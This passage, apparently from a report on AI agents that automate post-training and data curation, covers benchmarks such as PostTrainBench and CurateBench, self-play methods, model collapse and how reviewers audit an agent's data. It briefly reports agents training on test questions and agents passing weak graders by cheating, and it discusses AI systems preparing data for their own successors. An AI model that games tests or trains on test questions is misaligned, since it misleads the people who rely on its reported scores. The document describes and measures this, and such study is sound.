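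The script used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The agent set it to go through 203,178 examples twice, which would have taken 25,398 steps. The command timed out after 5 hours and 43 minutes, with 9,646 steps completed.

The agent could have foreseen this. Each step took about 2.1 seconds, so the whole job needed

25,398 × 2.1 seconds ≈ 15 hours

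on a chip that the agent had for only ten. A hundred trial steps would have revealed the problem in under four minutes. Instead, the failed attempt used up more than half of the budget.

With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained the model on them once. Training finished, but the test program crashed because the trained copy was missing a file. Gemma 3 can also read images, and the software needed the file with its image settings. The agent worked this out from the error message and downloaded the file from the original model's page. The trained model then solved 43 of 150 problems.

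For its last attempt, the agent trained the model on 30,000 examples, going through them twice. The model then solved 56 of 150 problems (37.3%). The whole run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and 104 turns. The calls to Opus cost $4.62, and the chip would have cost up to about $30 to rent.

The agent collected far more data than it could use, and its final model trained on at most 15% of the original examples. The model solved 13 more problems out of 150 when it trained on more of them, which is only modest evidence that the extra examples helped. Choosing a good subset and timing the first attempt properly would probably have raised the score more than another search for data.

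### Where agents beat the official models

On function calling, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89%, compared with 67% for Google's instruct version. An agent also raised SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for the official version, even though Hugging Face had post-trained that model for using tools. On GPQA, an agent's version of Gemma also beat the official one, but only by 33% to 31%.

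A narrow target makes the job easier. The part of BFCL used here requires a simple call with exact argument values, so a script can show the agent exactly what went wrong. Public data sets also contain many similar calls. Google had to make its model reasonably good at conversation, coding, other languages and refusing dangerous requests as well, while the agent could ignore all of these. Nobody measured whether the agent's version of Gemma could still hold a conversation.

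The 89% was also far from typical. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8% across all its function-calling jobs, partly because it sometimes trained on the test questions and received the base model's score as a penalty. Other agents' scores on this test also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17.8 points for Opus 4.6. A developer could run an agent several times and keep the best model, but shouldn't expect a score like 89% from a single attempt.

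### Later scores and a model trained for the job

Scores on PostTrainBench rose quickly. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%. In the version of their study for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Rank and colleagues report a combined score of about 28% for agents, compared with about 51% for the official models.

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, tested newer agents on version 1.1, which has the same four base models and also uses seven tests. They also used PostTrainBench-Lite, a five-hour version from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6, with three base models and four tests (AIME, GSM8K, HumanEval and BFCL). Its score for each job is

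r = (agent's score − base score) / (official score − base score)

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. Matching the official model on every job would therefore give 100%, and beating it on one job can't make up for failure on another.

| Model running the agent | PostTrainBench 1.1 (%) | PostTrainBench-Lite (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 13.1 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.2 | 44.0 |
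| GPT-5.5 | 27.8 | 53.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 29.5 | 56.4 |
| RSI-Dojo-35B | 30.0 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.4 | 62.9 |

If version 1.1 kept the original baselines, DeepSeek's 36.4% closed about two thirds of the gap. That is well above the roughly 30% that Rank and colleagues thought formatting alone could give, so the best agents were probably teaching their models more than formatting.

Finding data took less skill than in the original setting because Gao and colleagues had already downloaded recommended data sets, along with others that agents had used in earlier published runs. Their harness also included written guidance on post-training, but their chip was less powerful than an H100. Overall, these changes seem to have made little difference to GPT-5.5, which scored 27.2% under the official conditions.

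RSI-Dojo-35B is a version of Qwen3.6-35B that Gao and colleagues trained to do this job. They first needed practice tasks, so agents searched recent research papers and an existing evaluation platform for data sets that could serve as target tests, and got the scoring programs to run. Of 547 candidates, 281 remained. The team dropped tests that gave unstable scores and kept only those on which GPT-5 mini beat a small base model by at least 10 points, because an agent can't use a test to guide its work if strong and weak models score about the same on it.

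Strong models then attempted the tasks, and the team kept 324 sessions in which the trained model had really improved. It removed sessions with common faults. Some agents trained repeatedly on tiny data sets without setting the token that marks the end of an answer, so their models never stopped writing. Others tried one training recipe after another without reading any of the model's wrong answers, or submitted the final model in a format the test program couldn't load.

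Training on those sessions raised the model's score from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The score of a much smaller 9-billion-parameter version rose from 7.7% to 16.5%. A fairly small open model can therefore learn from examples to manage post-training, but the examples came from stronger models, and the results don't show that it can surpass them.

### When only the data can change

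PostTrainBench gives a model one final score, which depends on the training method and settings as well as the quality of the data. The company DatologyAI isolates the effect of the data in CurateBench, where the agent can change nothing else. DatologyAI's *DataSmith* (2026) introduces this benchmark and the company's harness for data research, also called DataSmith.

DatologyAI, which sells data curation, designed the benchmark, supplied the tools and ran the comparison. The results are best read as a vendor's test of its own product, although the design is clear enough to make them informative.

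Every submission goes through the same fine-tuning procedure, with 350 steps on 367 million tokens. The agent can make 20 submissions, with no time limit between them. It can download data or have a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model write some, and it must remove test questions before training. The agent's target is a single trained model's average score on AIME, GSM8K, HumanEval and BFCL, so getting worse at arithmetic offsets gains in function calling.

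DatologyAI compared two harnesses, Claude Code and DataSmith, using every combination of four language models and three base models. Both harnesses had the same data tools and submission limit. DataSmith won all twelve comparisons, by an average of 5.1 points. If the harnesses were equally good, one of them would win all twelve by luck about once in 2,000 experiments, so chance is unlikely to explain the result.

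DataSmith used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as Claude Code and cost more per submission. The comparison held training computation equal but not spending on the agent, so some of the 5.1-point difference may reflect more work by the same language model. DatologyAI argues that the extra spending is worthwhile because chip time will soon cost far more than the agent's reasoning.

The two harnesses did behave differently. In nine of the twelve Claude Code runs, the agent brought in no new data. It launched a training run, read the scores, adjusted the mixture slightly and launched another, much as agents did in Curation-Bench. DataSmith divides the work between a strategist and three kinds of helper, which find data sets, examine wrong answers and write new examples. A coordinating agent decides which to call and keeps a record of every experiment. On average, DataSmith tried 6.6 times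 as many new data sets and 1.8 times as many distinct research ideas as Claude Code.

That made the choice of harness matter more than the choice of language model. GLM-5.2 running in DataSmith beat Opus 5 running in Claude Code on all three base models, even though Opus 5 was the strongest and most expensive model in the comparison. DatologyAI also reports that every DataSmith run was still improving in its final quarter, which suggests that the agent could have found further improvements with more than 20 submissions.

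The best result was with SmolLM3-3B, where Opus 5 in DataSmith beat the official instruct model by 3 points using 734 million training tokens, compared with about 148 billion for the official version. As with Gemma and function calling, the comparison favours the agent, because it worked towards four tests while Hugging Face was building a general assistant. The agent could also study its model's wrong answers on those tests between submissions.

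### Improving several abilities at once

Ordinary post-training has to improve many abilities in one model, and other researchers have adapted PostTrainBench to test this. In *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026), for example, an agent has to produce a single model with the highest average score on six tests.

ParetoRSI-Gym, the five-subject benchmark from October 2026, adds a hidden set of tests. Agents saw results on the visible set after each round, and Wang and colleagues scored the models on the hidden set. They report two kinds of average over the five subjects and three base models, both based on the round with the best visible scores.

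| Agent | Change in points | Average relative change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | +2.3 | +9.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.6 | +3.1 |
| CheetahClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.3 | +2.9 |

The last agent, which uses an open-source harness, lowered scores overall when changes are measured in points, but raised them when changes are measured as a percentage of the starting score. The results differ because the same change in points is a larger percentage of a low starting score. Its version of Ministral 3B gained 9.8 points in medicine, which was 41% of a low starting score. Its version of Olmo 3 7B lost at least 16 points in mathematics in every round, but that was only about 23% of a high starting score. The total in points is the better measure of what these models lost.

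Even Claude Code's 2.3-point gain came mostly from one base model. The individual scores work out to gains of 5.3 points on Ministral (which had the lowest starting scores), 1.7 on Qwen3-4B and almost nothing on Olmo. Agents tended to raise scores in medicine and code and lower them in mathematics, where Qwen and Olmo were already fairly good.

Later rounds often undid earlier gains. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and base model, the best visible score came before the last round. If Claude Code had handed in its final models, its average gain would have been 1.0 point instead of 2.3. An agent can avoid this loss without any skill in data work by saving every model and returning the one with the best score, but it is much harder to keep improving one subject without damaging another.

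The visible scores were a reasonable guide to the hidden ones. Wang and colleagues followed Codex's work on Qwen3-4B round by round and found that the two scores moved in the same direction. For code, the visible score stayed within 3 points of where it started, while the hidden score rose by as much as 11 points. The agent was evidently not just fitting its data to the questions it could see.

ParetoRSI-Gym involved much less training than CurateBench. Each round allows about a twenty-fourth as many tokens as one CurateBench submission, and there are 5 rounds instead of 20 submissions. ParetoRSI-Gym also covers more subjects, so its smaller gains don't show that its agents were worse at choosing data.

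### How much depends on the harness

Other experiments support DatologyAI's finding that the same model can do much better or worse in a different harness. In the March results from PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own Codex harness and 7.7% in the open-source OpenCode. The lower score barely beats that of an untouched base model. Opus 4.5 scored about 17% in both OpenCode and Claude Code, so a developer's own harness doesn't always help.

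Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It improved Qwen3-4B's score on the hidden tests by 4.3 points when running in Codex, 2.6 in Claude Code and 0.2 in CheetahClaw. They ran each combination only once, so the order of the first two could easily change if the runs were repeated.

Researchers have also built harnesses for this kind of work, and Gao and colleagues describe two that concentrate on data. DataMaster arranges different attempts at building a data set as branches of a tree. The branches share a pool of sources the agent has found and a record of what worked, so one branch can use another's discoveries. ANDES is an add-on skill for writing synthetic data, in which reports on the trained model's weaknesses guide what to write next.

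*General Reasoning Average on PostTrainBench*, a results table on the benchmark-score site Wizwand, lists GLM-4.7 at 31.9% with ANDES and about 20% with only the surrounding harness. The official models score 44.8% on the same average. This average differs from the usual one, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 23.2% and 51.1% from March. The ANDES developers also reported their own result. Still, GLM-4.7 had done no better than untouched base models in the original tests, so the supporting software seems to have taken it from failing at the job to doing a fair part of it.

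Much of what a good harness adds is human-written instructions that experienced engineers already know to follow, such as to read the model's wrong answers before changing the data. The strongest results in these tests therefore partly measure how well people have described the job, even when nobody intervenes during a run.

### The scale of the jobs tested

Most of these jobs are small. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026) is an exception among the post-training tests because it uses a 30-billion-parameter model that handles text, images, audio and video. In each run, an agent has to improve the model on one of eight tasks. The agent starts from an instruct version, so it is refining a finished assistant instead of building one. OpenRSI, a research group with partners at several universities, plans far larger tests, in which agents start from a recipe that people have developed and try to beat it.

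| Test | Size of the trained model | Limit for one run |
|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench | 1.7–4 billion parameters | one H100 chip for 10 hours |
| CurateBench | 1.7–4 billion | 20 submissions of 367 million tokens each |
| ParetoRSI-Gym | 3–7 billion | 5 rounds of up to 15 million tokens each |
| MMPostTrainBench | 30 billion | eight graphics processors for 24 hours |
| OpenRSI, pretraining (planned) | 0.55–2.5 billion | 18,432 H100-hours |
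| OpenRSI, post-training (planned) | 122 billion | 20,864 H100-hours |

The completed tests cover the kind of work a small team might do, adapting an existing model to a few measurable tasks with mostly public data. Agents can now do that work from start to finish. On a single well-defined skill, they sometimes beat the official version of the model. On a handful of skills, they have come close to it or slightly passed it with one base model.

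No completed test requires an agent to prepare a full pretraining set. Apertus 1.0 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 40,000 times as many as one CurateBench submission uses. Hugging Face's mixture experiment used far more computation than any completed test in the table, but people had already collected the data pool and built the training tools. Experiments such as DataEvolve and AutoData worked on pretraining data at larger scales, but each covered only one or two steps of the job.

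The tests also leave out most of what makes post-training data hard to specify. Each test starts by giving the agent a score to work towards. A company preparing a general assistant has to decide how the model should refuse a request, when it should admit doubt and which languages need more attention, and then find a way to measure the result. It may also need data that it has to buy or that only its own users can provide, which an agent restricted to public data sets does not have to obtain.

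Mistakes also cost more in a larger job. Opus 4.5 lost 57% of its time on HumanEval to a training run that could never have finished, which wasted about $17 of chip time at $3 an hour. Losing the same share of OpenRSI's planned post-training run would waste nearly 12,000 H100-hours, or about $36,000. At that scale an agent has to rely more on small trials, which have often been poor predictors of how data behaves in a full training run.

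## When a model trains on data it prepared itself

In most of the experiments described so far, a strong model prepared data for a weaker one. When a model prepares data for itself or a similar successor, no stronger model supplies the knowledge it lacks. Its mistakes can also affect both the data it prepares and how it grades that data.

In the earlier problem about numbers divisible by 6 or 10 but not by 15, the model's most common answer, 167, was wrong. If the model marked its own work by majority vote, it would train on 167 and then give that answer more often. More attempts wouldn't help, because a larger sample only makes the vote more certain to pick 167.

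### Where new information comes from

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that a model that writes problems, solves them and marks the answers draws only on its own weights. This adds no information in the strict sense, but it can make existing information easier to use. For example, a model that can multiply can work out that 89 × 97 = 8,633, then set itself the problem of factoring 8,633 into two primes. It already has the answer, which it might not have been able to find by factoring.

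Anything beyond that has to come from outside the weights or from extra computation.

| Source | What it adds | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The web | facts that the model never learned | pages can be wrong, and the model has to recognise what it doesn't know |
| Running code | a program's real output | tests can miss faults |
| A proof checker | whether each step of a proof follows | the formal statement may not match the intended one |
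| Experiments | measurements of the world or of a trial model | they take time and money |
| Search | good answers that the model finds only occasionally | something has to recognise a good answer |

If a model solves a problem only some of the time, it can search for a solution by making many attempts. A checker can pick out the successful ones, and training on them can teach the model to succeed at the first attempt, without repeating the search. Search offers little help with problems that the model almost never solves.

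### SEAL

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write its own fine-tuning examples and rewarded it when they helped. Their method, SEAL, teaches the model the contents of a passage as follows:

1. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, reads the passage and writes five alternative lists of things that follow from it.
2. The system fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each list.
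3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The system finds the list that led to the best answers and trains the original model to write more lists like it.

After two rounds of 50 passages each, the researchers tested the model on new passages, either one at a time or 200 together.

| Training data | One passage (% correct) | 200 passages (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
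| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's lists, before SEAL | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's lists | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's lists, after SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

A small model therefore learned to write lists that helped it about as much as lists written by a much larger model. With 200 passages, learning to write better lists raised its score by only 2.8 points, or about 27 of 974 questions. Some of the benefit may come from length, since simply asking for longer lists also helped.

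The model wrote its training data, but the source passages came from outside, as did the questions and answers used to grade that data and determine the reward. Most documents do not come with such questions. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write them while the passage is still in its context, but then gaps in its understanding would also affect the grading.

SEAL also takes a lot of computation, because judging one list means fine-tuning and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Judging five lists for each of a million documents would take 42,000 to 62,500 hours. Further rounds brought smaller gains. As the model learned new passages one after another, it also gradually forgot earlier ones.

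In a second experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model chose how to vary a few example puzzles and which training settings to use. Its choices led to a correct answer in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%), up from 20% before SEAL. The attempts covered only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because a procedure designed by people could solve them all. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) also has the model write the instructions for creating the data. Qwen2.5-7B, which was also used for SEAL, often failed to produce usable instructions.

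### Self-play

In self-play, a model writes problems as well as answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used Python to check both. The model proposes a short program and an input, such as a program that returns the second-smallest number in a list, and the list 7, 3, 5. Python runs the program twice to confirm that it works and gives the same output each time, in this case 5. The system can then hide one part of the example and ask the model to supply it:

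- Given the program and the list, the model predicts the output.
- Given the program and the output, it finds a list that works. Any valid list counts, because Python checks the answer by running the program.
- Given several inputs with their outputs and a short description, it writes the program, which Python tests on further inputs.

The model earns a reward for solving problems and another for proposing useful ones. If it solves a proposed problem a fraction r of the time, the proposal earns

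1 − r, or 0 if r is 0 or 1

With eight attempts, a problem solved once earns 0.875, one solved seven times earns 0.125, and an impossible problem earns nothing.

This training started from one trivial program and raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on nine coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Among comparable models trained on problems people had collected, the best scored 48.6. Larger models gained more: scores rose by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and by 13.2 at 14 billion. On problems like those used in training, the smallest model levelled off while the others kept improving.

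The mathematics score rose most, from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model had practised only on code. Some of the gain probably came from ability that the base model already had but used badly. The official instruct version of the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B scored 37.0. "Zero data" describes only the self-play stage, since Qwen's developers had already pretrained the model on a huge amount of human writing and code.

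In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a base model without using Python. The Challenger writes problems near the limit of the Solver's ability, and the Solver attempts them. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct. *R-Zero* reports gains for Qwen3-4B of 6.5 points in mathematics and 7.5 in general reasoning. But the marking gradually becomes less reliable as the Challenger writes harder problems, because the Solver's most common answer is more often wrong.

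Open-ended requests have no single correct answer to vote on. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had one 3-billion-parameter Llama model write requests and answer them, while a separate reward model scored the answers. The trained model won 40.6% of comparisons with the original, almost the same as a model trained on an existing set of requests (40.9%). The original would win about a third of comparisons against itself and tie another third. Applying self-play to the model already trained on existing requests raised its win rate from 40.9% to 43.1%.

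Self-play sometimes went wrong. With an earlier reward model, the Solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, even when that made no sense. Kuba and colleagues reduced such problems by also having the original model score each exchange for quality, but the requests still became strange. After 1,000 steps, one request was for instructions to build a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using a single scuba tank. The answer gave the pressure at that depth as about 1,000 times that at sea level, when it is about 11 times. No step in the training loop checked such claims against a source.

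### Where the gains stop

Newer methods are designed to keep self-play going for longer. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a version of R-Zero that keeps the problems varied. *Tool-R0* (2026) applies self-play to tool use, and *MM-Zero* (2026) applies it to questions about images. In *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), the model that judges the answers also keeps learning.

| Method | Rounds | Result |
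|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, as tested in *R-Diverse* | 5 | mathematics score fell from 49.1 after round 3 to 42.9 |
| *R-Diverse* | 5 | still rising, at 52.6 in mathematics |
| *Tool-R0* | 5 | smaller models peaked around round 3, a larger one was still improving |
| *MM-Zero* | 5 | still rising |
| J-Zero, by Chu and colleagues | 10 | still rising |

J-Zero has the longest run of gains. Its judge trains on pairs of answers ranked by how they were produced. The method assumes that the Solver's answers are better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has practised answering, and that an answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of a task is better than one written in a single attempt. When Claude Opus 4.8 checked these assumptions, it preferred the assembled answer only 21% of the time in round 1, so most of those early pairs were ranked wrongly, but it did so 70% to 80% of the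 time in later rounds.

With Qwen3-4B, J-Zero raised the average score from 44.9 to 54.4 on tests with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended tests. With a judge that never changed, scores levelled off after about three rounds and ended at 52.7 and 16.4. Training with the fixed judge thus gave about four fifths of J-Zero's full gain on checkable tests and three fifths on open-ended ones. That judge was an existing model trained on preference data that people had helped to prepare, so much of what the Solver learned may have come from outside the system. The Solver trained for only 15 steps in each round, so ten rounds amount to 150 steps.

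Older methods, in which a model trains on its own successful answers, show the same early peak. *Better, Faster* (2026) describes two such methods that improved a small model's medical answers at first, then made them worse within five rounds, possibly because they collected too many easy examples. With a version that collected harder examples, the answers kept improving, but by less each round. In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026), scores levelled off after the third of six rounds.

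Liu and colleagues think that these loops stall because they produce more data without producing more to learn. They estimate the learnable information in a data set as

Σᵢ (loss on token i when first seen − loss on token i after training)

Loss stays high on random digits and low on boilerplate, so neither adds much. On a new but understandable kind of problem, loss starts high and ends low. When Liu and colleagues repeated self-play with Absolute Zero's three kinds of task, this quantity went up and down instead of growing. The Solver got worse and the problems became repetitive. The measure is new, and it counts any pattern a model can learn, including useless ones.

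They recommend passing the Solver's improvements back to the parts that write and mark problems, increasing the model's size or thinking time, and bringing in outside material chosen to match the model's current weaknesses. A fixed collection of documents isn't enough, because the model eventually exhausts it. An agent with a browser could look for new material after each round, although recognising gaps in its own knowledge remains difficult. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) takes the simpler approach of mixing a few human-written examples into R-Zero's loop to keep its problems sensible.

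### Model collapse

Repeated training on model output can also destroy what a model has already learned, an effect called model collapse. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites several 2024 papers on it, including one in *Nature* by Shumailov and colleagues. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new data set, fine-tuned the next model on that, and so on. Later models became worse at predicting real text, and by the ninth generation a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

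Rare material disappears first. Suppose a data set has 100 sentences, one of them in Scots. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new sentences, which become the only training data for the next model. The chance that none of them is in Scots is

(1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If that happens, no later model in the chain can learn Scots from its data. The chance that Scots has disappeared is about 53% after two generations, 73% after five and 84% after ten. A larger data set protects a dialect only if it contains more examples of that dialect. A dialect with one sentence in 10,000 is just as likely to vanish when each generation writes 10,000 sentences.

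Selection can also make rare text rarer, even when chance plays no part. If a quality filter is half as likely to keep a Scots sentence as an English one, the share of Scots falls from 1% to about 0.13% in three rounds of filtering, however large the data set is.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied to an early version of the Shumailov paper, before *Nature* published it, that developers don't normally throw away their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), they analysed a simple statistical model, linear regression. If the first model's error is E and each generation's data replaces the last, the error of the nth model is nE. If each generation's data is added to everything before it, the error is

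E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds 1.65E. The tenth model's error is therefore 10E with replacement and 1.55E with accumulation. Their experiments with small language models and with generators of images and molecules also found that keeping the original data prevented collapse. In the example above, the original Scots sentence would stay in every training set.

Developers now train models on huge amounts of synthetic text, usually mixed with original text, so few would expect it to ruin a model automatically. But even if they keep the original data, it becomes a smaller share of training as the synthetic data grows, and new web crawls may contain unlabelled model output. An agent should therefore save dated copies of its sources and record which text a model wrote.

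Self-training can also make a model's answers less varied while its scores are still rising. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes earlier findings that repeated post-training improved models' first attempts but reduced the variety of their answers and worsened their performance on unfamiliar problems. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites research in which self-play collapsed unless something controlled what entered the training set and tied the rewards to reality.

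### What developers have published

Developers already use one model to prepare data for the next. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how earlier Qwen2.5 models extracted text from PDFs, corrected it, and wrote textbooks, questions and code. This added trillions of tokens to Qwen3's pretraining data. To train DeepSeek-R1, also released in 2025, DeepSeek used an intermediate version of the model to produce about 600,000 examples of reasoning, keeping only the good answers. It then added about 200,000 other examples and fine-tuned the original base model on the whole set.

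These are cases of models preparing data for their successors, but people designed both procedures. Both procedures also used outside information, such as the PDF documents for Qwen3 and problems with known answers for DeepSeek-R1.

Companies write much less about data when they discuss self-improvement more broadly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, and that agents can now delegate hours of work to other agents. The company writes "We are not there yet" about AI systems that could develop their own successors without people. More code doesn't necessarily mean better models, and the eightfold increase doesn't show how much of the work involved training data.

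### Compounding gains or a plateau

A better model can write better data, which trains a better model, so in principle the gains could compound. In *FormulaSPIN* (2026), a model generated spreadsheet formulas for its own training. The share that exactly matched the correct formula rose from 71.4% to 76.1% over successive rounds, and syntax errors fell from 4.6% to 1.8%. But the gains shrank after three or four rounds, as the data approached the limit of the model's ability.

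Whether gains compound depends on how each round's gain compares with the last. If the first round adds g points and each later round adds r times as much as the one before, the total approaches

g / (1 − r), for r below 1

If the first round of training raises a model's score by 4 points and each later round gains r times as much as the one before, the total gain approaches 8 points when r is 0.5 and 40 when r is 0.9. Progress is steady if r stays at 1 and compounds if r is above 1. In most of the experiments with a fixed model size, r seems to be below 1. Test scores slightly exaggerate the slowdown because they can't exceed 100%, but that doesn't explain why some models got worse.

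Even if models of one size stop improving, the next generation can still improve. A developer can give the next model more parameters, more computing power and new sources, so that it starts from a higher level. Absolute Zero and Tool-R0 both worked better with larger models, which supports this argument. Software also offers a vast supply of checkable problems. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a model trained by creating and repairing bugs in real programs did better than models trained on bug descriptions and tests written by people.

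The same evidence could mean that progress will plateau. Larger models and new sources come from outside the loop, so progress may depend on how fast developers can supply them. Progress may also be slower in subjects that lack reliable checkers than in mathematics and code. But most of the loops that stalled used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and their limits may not apply to the strongest models.

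In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on this question. Experts there disagreed about whether progress was more likely to speed up or level off, according to the center's January 2026 report, *When AI Builds AI*. The report warns that new data may not resolve the disagreement, because people with different assumptions can interpret the same results differently.

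A more direct test would have each version of a model prepare data for the next, while keeping model size and training computation fixed. If later versions produced larger gains than earlier ones, that would be evidence that the gains from data preparation itself compound. Comparing ordinary product releases can't show this, because developers change the hardware, training methods and data all at once.

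## Checking the finished data and the agent's conduct

Whoever accepts or rejects an agent's data set needs the data itself, the scripts that produced it and a log of what the agent did. It makes sense to run the checks that take the least computation first, so that a set with an obvious fault fails before anyone uses chip time on it. Kang and colleagues' Curation-Bench software checks each submission's format and size before auditing it for leaks. It also saves the script, the list of chosen examples, the audit result and the scores from every attempt.

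### Origin and licence of each source

The agent should deliver a manifest, a file with an entry for every source:

```yaml
- source: owner/weather-tools
  fetched: 2026-11-14
  licence: CC-BY-4.0
  licence_seen_at: the publisher's own site
  derived_from: [api-docs-crawl, model-written]
  writer: Qwen3.8-27B
  rows: 41208
  sha256: 9b1d4c...
```

The reviewer adds up the row counts in the manifest and compares the total with the number of rows in the data. If the data has more rows, some of them have no stated origin, and that is enough reason to send the set back. Recomputing the hash in the last line shows whether the file has changed since the agent recorded the hash.

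The reviewer should check licences separately because the labels on data hubs are unreliable. Longpre and colleagues (2023) audited more than 1,800 text data sets in *The Data Provenance Initiative* and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them and had error rates above 50%. The reviewer should follow each `derived_from` entry back to the original publisher, starting with the largest sources. For rows written by a model, the reviewer should also check that model's terms of use, since some companies forbid customers to train competing models on their models' output.

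### Format

For a set of conversations, a script can check that every row loads, that the turns alternate, that no reply is empty and that no conversation is too long for the trained model. The reviewer should then print a few rows exactly as the model will receive them, including the markers that the training software adds. This would reveal a missing end-of-answer token, which left some agents' models unable to stop writing in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

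If the set contains tasks with graders, the script should run each grader twice, on a correct solution and on an empty one. Faulty graders are common even in published collections. Rajan cites an audit of 1,968 terminal tasks, which found that an agent could pass 323 of them (16%) by cheating. At that rate, a reviewer who tried to cheat on 20 random tasks would have a 97% chance of finding at least one weak grader.

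It is less clear how much harm weak graders do. In one experiment that Rajan cites, leaky tests changed scores on unseen problems by only 0.20 points. In another, mentioned earlier, scores fell 7 points when half of the graders were too lenient. A reviewer might reasonably repair a few weak graders and keep the rest of the set.

### Reading a random sample

Scripts can't check whether an explanation is right or a reply is useful, so a person has to read some of the data. The reviewer should choose the random seed for this sample after the agent delivers the data, so that the agent can't predict which items the reviewer will read.

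If a share p of the items is faulty, the chance that n random items contain no faults is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A reviewer who finds no faults in 300 randomly chosen items can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. Finding one fault raises that limit to 1.6%, and finding three raises it to 2.6%.

The calculation assumes that the reader notices every fault. A reader who notices 70% of them has in effect read only 210 items, so the limit after a clean sample is 1.4%. Readers easily miss a wrong derivative or an altered dose, and they catch more of these errors with the original page beside the item.

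A sample of the whole set also reveals little about small sources, because a source that supplies 1% of the rows will contribute only about three of the 300 items. If the manifest lists 20 sources, the reviewer could read 60 items from each. Finding no faults in a source's 60 items would indicate that its fault rate is below about 5%.

Rare faults are out of reach. If 0.01% of ten million items are leaked test questions, the set contains 1,000 of them, enough to cover most of a typical test. The chance that a sample of 300 misses them all is

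(1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰ ≈ 97%

To have a 95% chance of finding even one, the reviewer would have to read about 30,000 items. At 30 seconds each, that would take 250 hours.

Having a model read everything doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose there are 1,000 leaks among 10 million items, and the model catches 90% of the leaks but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless items. It would flag 900 leaks and about 100,000 harmless items, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be an actual leak. Finding leaks this rare takes a program that looks for them specifically.

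### Duplicate and leak tests

The reviewer should run deduplication and decontamination programs over the whole set, using the methods the agent should already have applied. The agent's log isn't enough, because it records only the tests the agent knew about. Whole-set searches are practical even for pretraining data. *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public website, uses exact text searches to report leaks in several open collections. Its software builds a compressed index of each collection, so it can look up a phrase without rereading every document.

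A program that searches the training data for leaked test questions may miss some. To test it, the reviewer can plant 60 test questions in a copy of the data, 20 of them word for word, 20 reworded and 20 translated. If the program finds all 20 exact copies but only 3 of the reworded questions and none of the translated ones, its report of "no leaks" means only that it found no exact copies.

Training a model and looking for suspiciously high scores can't replace the search. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, researchers continued the pretraining of four small models on 25 billion tokens and put five copies of test questions from GSM8K and MBPP into the first 2 billion. Scores jumped, but the advantage shrank as training went on. A leak early in training may therefore leave little trace in the final score.

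### A trial training run

The reviewer should train a model from the delivered files, instead of accepting the agent's model or its scores, to confirm that the files produce the reported gain. The reviewer should compare this model with one trained on the same number of tokens from the current data set, or from a random sample of the same pool. Each needs at least two or three runs with different seeds because of the noise described earlier. The tests should also cover abilities that the agent wasn't trying to improve, since gains in medicine came with losses in mathematics in ParetoRSI-Gym.

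A trial of pretraining data produces base models, which need solved examples in the prompt. In a lecture on evaluation, Lambert gives the usual number of examples as five for MMLU and eight for GSM8K. Both models in the trial must get the same examples.

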